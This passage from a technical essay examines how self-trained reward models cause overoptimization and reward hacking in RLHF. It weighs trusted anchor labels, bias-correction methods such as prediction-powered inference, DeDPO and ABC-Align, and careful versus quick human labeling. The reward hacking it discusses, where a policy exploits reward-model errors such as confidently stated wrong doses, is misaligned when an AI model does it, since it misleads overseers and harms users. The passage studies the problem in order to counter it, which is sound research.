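A stronger reply is that self-training can reduce ordinary overoptimization. If responses unlike the training data cause most of the decline, as Gao and colleagues believe, then pseudo-labeling the policy's own responses, as the West-of-N method described earlier does, could help by adding those responses to the reward model's training data. Self-training might therefore protect a policy from errors caused by gaps in the training data while strengthening errors that came from the labelers, and the net effect would depend on which errors were more common.

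### The missing comparison

The best test of lock-in would compare policies trained on self-trained reward models with policies trained on human-labeled ones, measuring both against a trusted reference as optimization steadily increases. Pace and colleagues come closest, having used their self-trained reward models for both best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning. Two separate judges, GPT-4 and a small model trained on held-out human comparisons, preferred the results to those from the original reward model.

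This is evidence against the idea that self-training usually ruins a policy. Two other results, both judged by GPT-4, also count against it. He and colleagues' self-trained reward model produced a policy that scored 2.29 on the MT-Bench conversation test instead of 1.76, and Huang and colleagues' policies did about as well as ones trained with all the human labels.

None of these results covers the point where the reward model's score and the true outcome diverge. The judges could also share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some of the reward hacking that an independent evaluator detected. No published experiment appears to measure, against a trusted reference, whether self-training changes the point at which overoptimization begins, so lock-in remains an inference from the mechanisms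 above.

The dose-question experiment proposed earlier could supply the missing measurement with one more step. Researchers would use each of its reward models to choose the best of 1, 16, 64 and 256 responses to new dose questions, then check the chosen answers against the reference book. If lock-in is real, accuracy should peak at fewer responses with the self-trained model than with the one trained only on the seed labels, or fall further after the peak. If the benefit of wider coverage outweighs lock-in, accuracy with the self-trained model should keep rising up to a larger number of responses.

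## What fresh human labels have to supply

Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data can't in general show whether imperfect labels will help. Their proof includes an example small enough to check by hand. Each case has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 at random. A supervisor labels each case 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so after training on those labels it answers 2u + z. The true answer is either ½u + v (world A) or its negative, −½u − v (world B).

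| Average squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training | −1 | +3 |

Each error is the sum of the squared coefficients. In world A, the supervisor's answers differ from the truth by 1.5u + z, so its error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The supervisor gets v right, but the student can't use v, so the student's error is larger by 1. In world B, the supervisor has v backward, so dropping v cuts that part of the error from 4 to 1 and makes the student more accurate than its supervisor.

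A developer without true answers sees only the cases, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers, which are identical in both worlds. More unlabeled cases would not reveal a difference. Any rule for deciding whether to use the student must therefore lead to the same decision in both worlds, and that decision will be wrong in one of them. But one accurate label is enough to tell the worlds apart. When u and v are both 1, the true answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B.

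Li and Cai call such trusted labels anchors. The number of anchors needed depends mainly on how noisy they are and how close the decision is:

labels needed ∝ (noise variance / margin²) × log(1 / acceptable chance of error)

The margin is the size of the gain or loss from training. If the margin is a tenth as large, the developer needs about 100 times as many labels. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on the size of the unlabeled pool.

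Checking several supervisors takes more labels only if the questions differ. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 labels were enough to check either 2 or 256 identical questions. With independent questions, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256. Their theory assumes squared loss and a linear student, and they tested it only on synthetic data, so these counts don't transfer to reward models. The impossibility result depends less on these assumptions, because it requires only two possible truths that fit the same unlabeled data.

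### Subtracting the bias

Anchors can also correct what a model's labels imply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic method. To estimate an average over many cases, average the model's labels, then subtract the average error that the model makes on the anchors:

corrected average = mean of model labels on N unjudged cases − mean of (model label − trusted label) on n anchor cases

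Suppose a developer wants to know how often the longer of two responses is better. The reward model picks the longer one in 47% of 100,000 unjudged pairs. On 1,000 anchor pairs, it picks the longer one 46% of the time, while trusted judges pick it 40% of the time. The model's figure is six points too high on the anchor pairs, so the corrected estimate for the unjudged pairs is 41%.

The 95% margin of error is:

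1.96 × √(variance of (model label − trusted label) / n + variance of model labels / N)

If the model and the judges disagree on 10% of the anchor pairs, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. The anchors alone would give 3.0 points, so the pseudo-labels make 1,000 trusted labels as informative as about 2,400. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, with the same six-point bias, the margin grows to 3.4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the model's labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's labels according to their quality.

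The basic method assumes that the reward model did not learn from the anchors, so the seed labels it was trained on can't serve as anchors. A model might agree with 98% of its seed labels and only 80% of new ones, and a correction based on the seed labels would change almost nothing. The anchors also have to resemble the cases they correct, so a developer needs new ones when the policy starts writing different responses.

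A corrected average doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In the example, the developer learns that the model picks long responses too often, but not which of the 47,000 choices to reverse.

### Putting the correction into training

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the same subtraction to the training loss. They worked with image generators and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their loss is:

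average loss on pseudo-labels, over all pairs + average of (loss on human label − loss on pseudo-label), over human-labeled pairs

The second term makes the loss unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss on human labels, however poor the pseudo-labels are. It does this by scaling up each human correction. Suppose people have judged one of four similar pairs. The model gives the first image a 0.9 chance of winning in all four, but the human judge preferred the second, which counts as 0. The training target for the judged pair becomes 0.9 + 4 × (0 − 0.9) = −2.7, while the other three targets stay at 0.9. The four targets now average 0, so the one human judgment offsets the pseudo-labels on all four pairs.

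In the main experiment, people labeled 1,250 pairs and a vision-language model labeled another 3,750. The model agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs. With the larger of two image generators, the corrected method scored 22.83 on PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference. This nearly matched the 22.84 from training on 5,000 human labels, four times as many as the corrected method used. The uncorrected mixture scored 22.61, and the 1,250 human labels alone scored 22.57.

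The results with the smaller generator are harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older image model that agreed with people about half the time, no better than guessing. The corrected method still scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, compared with 21.91 with the good labels and 21.76 with human labels alone. CLIP's labels added almost no information about preferences, so something else about the method must have produced the gain over human labels alone. With the larger generator, CLIP's labels brought no such gain, as the theory predicts.

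The correction helped least with self-training, where the image generator supplied its own pseudo-labels. It raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.05 over uncorrected training. Pham and colleagues prefer an outside labeler because, if the model has trained on the human labels, its pseudo-labels come to match them and the correction shrinks to zero. This is the seed-label problem again, and a developer can avoid it only by keeping some human labels out of the labeler's training.

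### Accepting some bias

Unbiased correction is noisy when human labels are scarce. If people have judged 1% of the pairs, the method multiplies every human correction by 100, including those caused by labeling mistakes. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that with n human labels, the variance of each training step can't fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation in the human-label signal that the pseudo-labels don't predict. Adding pseudo-labels doesn't lower this bound. This fits an experiment by Pham and colleagues, in which increasing the pseudo-labels from 3,000 to 98,000 barely changed the corrected method's score.

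ABC-Align gets below the floor by correcting only part of the bias. With B for the size of the pseudo-labels' bias, the best share to correct is roughly:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Suppose S is 1 and there are 100 human labels, so S/n is 0.01. If B is 0.3, the method corrects 90% of the bias. If B is 0.1, it corrects half, which gives half the expected squared error of full correction. With 10,000 human labels and the same B, it would correct 99%. The formula therefore gives pseudo-labels more weight mainly when there are too few human labels to measure their bias well. In practice nobody knows B or S, so the method tunes the share of the bias it corrects during training.

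Frankel and colleagues tested this on a reward model built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training only its final scoring layer. With 1% of the human labels and the rest supplied by a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, the reward model reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for training on the human labels alone. The teacher's errors were random, which is the easy case. The researchers then tried a setup in which people labeled 5% of the pairs and the teachers were other reward models, whose mistakes were concentrated on features such as length and formatting.

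| Teacher's agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Simple mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

These are good results for partial correction, and they come from reward models rather than image generators. Oddly, ABC-Align gained five points over human labels alone in the last row, where the teacher was an untrained scoring layer that had no information about preferences. As with CLIP, some of the benefit apparently comes from the training procedure rather than the pseudo-labels' content.

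Partial correction is particularly risky for blind spots because ABC-Align uses one correction share for all pairs, based on the overall bias. A slice that makes up 1% of the data adds little to that bias even if every label in it is wrong. If the teacher is excellent elsewhere, the overall bias will be small, so the method will correct less and leave more of the slice's error in place. Frankel and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from using a single share.

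### Buying the labels that matter most

All of these methods use whatever human labels they are given, usually a random sample. A developer might do better by choosing which pseudo-labels to check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this for math problems with known answers, using the policy's majority votes as pseudo-labels. They developed CARE, a method for finding the wrong pseudo-labels that would change training the most if corrected.

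The effect of a human correction on training can be measured as the distance between the training signal from the pseudo-label and the signal from the true answer. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If two of the other three are right, the distance is about 5.3, because a correction makes training reward the right answer instead of the wrong one. If none of the eight is right, the distance is only 2.8, because there is no correct attempt to reward.

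Computing the distance requires the true label, so CARE has to predict the distance before obtaining one. A small classifier first estimates whether each pseudo-label is right, using signals such as the length of the model's attempts, how much they agree and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates the distance. CARE obtains true answers for the problems with the largest estimated distances and discards the others.

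When CARE chose 20% of the problems to label with true answers, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6% on six math benchmarks, close to the 44.6% it reached with true answers for all of them. With no true answers, it averaged 36.5%. True answers for a random 20% didn't help. The model averaged 35.5%, because the wrong pseudo-labels on the other problems still made training collapse. CARE's lead therefore comes partly from discarding doubtful labels, as well as from choosing which ones to correct. The 4-billion-parameter model fell further short of full labeling, averaging 37.1% against 41.1%.

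I would be cautious about applying this to preferences, because CARE has the same weakness as a confidence filter. If a reward model consistently prefers wrong doses that are stated confidently, the classifier may pass those labels without requesting any human checks, and it then gets no examples showing that they are wrong. A developer could reduce that danger by using part of the labeling budget on random pairs, including ones where the model has high confidence. Those random checks would also provide an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which hand-picked hard cases can't provide without reweighting.

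### New labels in every round

A one-time set of anchors goes out of date as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests what happens when developers keep collecting labels. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reference model chose the better response in each pair, and a much smaller reward model learned from those choices. The researchers then trained the policy again. This loop is information-open, unlike self-training, because the new labels come from outside the reward model.

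Overoptimization shrank over the rounds. In round one, the policy's score from the reference model fell below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point. In later rounds, the better methods kept that score positive. Most methods gained little after round three, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after round four.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Restarting the policy from the same original model each time was the safest choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover, even after fresh labels had improved the reward model.

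This is fairly direct evidence that fresh labels fix gaps in coverage. It doesn't show whether they also fix mistakes that labelers share, because Wolf and colleagues used the same reference model to supply the labels and to grade the results.

### When the anchors share the mistake

The correction formula removes the difference between the model and whoever supplies the anchors. If those people make the same mistakes as the original labelers, the formula treats the mistakes as correct. In the earlier example with 1,000 seed labels, people chose a well-written falsehood over the true answer 80% of the time, and the reward model learned to choose it every time. Measured against fresh labels from the same people, the model's bias would be 20 percentage points, when it is actually 100. Even a perfect correction would leave the reward model wrong 80% of the time, and its training loss would be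 "unbiased" only in the statistical sense.

This is the main objection to relying on anchors, and it applies to every experiment in this section that used preference labels. Frankel et al. and Pham et al. both treat recorded human preferences as the truth, so their results have the same limit as the earlier experiments with hidden labels.

A preference shared by the judge and the reference labels can even make a good correction look harmful. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes attempts to remove a language-model judge's preference for long answers. This helped on LLMBar, where the human reference labels don't share the preference. On Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, the corrected judge recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. GPT-4 rewards detail, so its rankings favor longer answers. Longer answers may have been better there,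 or GPT-4 may have the same bias as the judge. The developer can't determine which from a test that uses GPT-4's rankings as the answer key.

The anchors therefore need to come from a source with different weaknesses. A pharmacist, for example, knows doses that an ordinary labeler doesn't. More time helps a hurried labeler who might otherwise judge by length or tone, but a labeler who doesn't know the dose won't learn it by rereading the answers. With a reference book, they could look it up. For code, running the program settles questions that reading it can't. An AI assistant is riskier because it may share pretraining, and therefore blind spots, with the reward model it is supposed to check.

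Later outcomes, such as whether a program kept working or a patient improved, are attractive because a persuasive tone can't influence them. But they take time to observe, and many things besides the response affect them. Usually only one of the two responses being compared gets used, so nobody finds out how the other would have done.

Human labelers could also use the extra time to follow the rule that helped Zhou's AI judges, which is to write down the dose before seeing either response. Nobody has shown that this works as well for people, but it would be easy to test.

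Evidence on better sources is thin. The closest study, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), uses a small trusted set to learn how much weight each ordinary training label deserves. One trusted set covers mathematics, science and coding, with judgments from qualified labelers or from automatic checks of the answer. A reward model trained on 155,000 ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot site had an average loss of 0.663 on such pairs. Guessing gives 0.693, so training on the ordinary labels barely helped the model predict the trusted judgments. After reweighting, the loss fell to 0.557. Some of the gap reflects subject matter rather than labeler quality, since most people on the site were asking about other things.

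Driss and colleagues mixed 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from a Gemini model. The plain mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but the reweighted mixture did better than either source. However many trusted pairs they had, they got the best results by reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest.

### Fewer labels and more time on each

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, argued in 2016 that if a system can learn from fewer labels, each label can cost more. This answers much of the objection about shared errors, which rests on the assumption that the seed labels stay as hasty as before. A developer who needs 90% fewer labels can spend the savings on making the remaining ones more carefully.

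Suppose the budget pays for 40,000 labels at five minutes each, which is about 3,333 hours. The same hours would be enough for 2,500 labels at 80 minutes each. Five minutes is too short for a pharmacist to look up the dose, check it against the patient's other medicines, write down the reasoning or ask a colleague, but 80 minutes is enough to do all of these.

Self-training on pseudo-labels already averages out random labeling errors, so the developer can spend the budget on reducing consistent mistakes. Another 40,000 quick labels from the same people wouldn't fix those.

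The benefit can also be sudden. In the drug-dose example, 40,000 quick labels would include 1,200 dose comparisons, 800 of them wrong, and the reward model would learn the wrong rule. If careful labelers were wrong only 10% of the time, 2,500 labels would include 75 dose comparisons, with seven or eight wrong. Most of the dose labels would then be right, so the same tendency to follow the majority would remove the remaining mistakes instead of spreading them. Even lowering the error rate from 60% to 40% could be enough.

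The example assumes that one label can replace 16, but two studies found smaller savings. He and colleagues reported a fourfold saving, which would leave time for 10,000 labels at 20 minutes each. Huang and colleagues used 15% of the labels, which would leave time for 6,000 at 33 minutes each. These are still large increases over five minutes per label, but both savings come from tests on ordinary labels, and nobody has measured them with labels that take longer.

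The most serious objection to Christiano is that a smaller set of labels is more likely to miss rare cases. A slice that makes up 1% of the data gets about 400 labels out of 40,000, but only 25 out of 2,500. A slice that makes up 0.1% gets two or three of the 2,500 on average, and there is an 8% chance that it gets none. Li and Cai prove that randomly chosen anchors have this limit, and that more unlabeled data can't make up for a region that no anchor covers.

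For measurement, 25 labels per slice are enough to detect a total failure but not to reliably identify a moderate drop in accuracy. If a developer holds the labels out of training and divides the data into 100 equal slices, a reward model that is right 80% of the time should get about 20 of the 25 pairs in each slice right. A slice where it gets none right would stand out. A slice where its true accuracy has dropped to 65% would typically show 16 right, but about five of 100 normal slices would score that low by chance.

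Even so, 400 labels are no better than 25 if most of them are wrong. On dose questions, the larger number would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. I think Christiano's side has much the stronger case when somebody already suspects a slice, because the developer doesn't have to sample at random. Labeling 200 extra dose questions at 80 minutes each would take 267 hours, or 8% of the budget.

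The reply is stronger for slices that nobody has thought of, and for those a mixed budget looks better than either extreme. Half of the hours would produce 20,000 quick labels and the other half 1,250 careful ones. If the careful labelers judged a random sample of the pairs that the quick labelers had judged, the developer could estimate the quick labelers' bias with the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, which works for predictions from any source, including people. The developer could then use the quick labels to search widely for places where the reward model and people disagree. This search would still miss a rare slice on which the quick labelers and the reward model make the same mistake, unless some of the 1,250 careful labels happened to fall in it.
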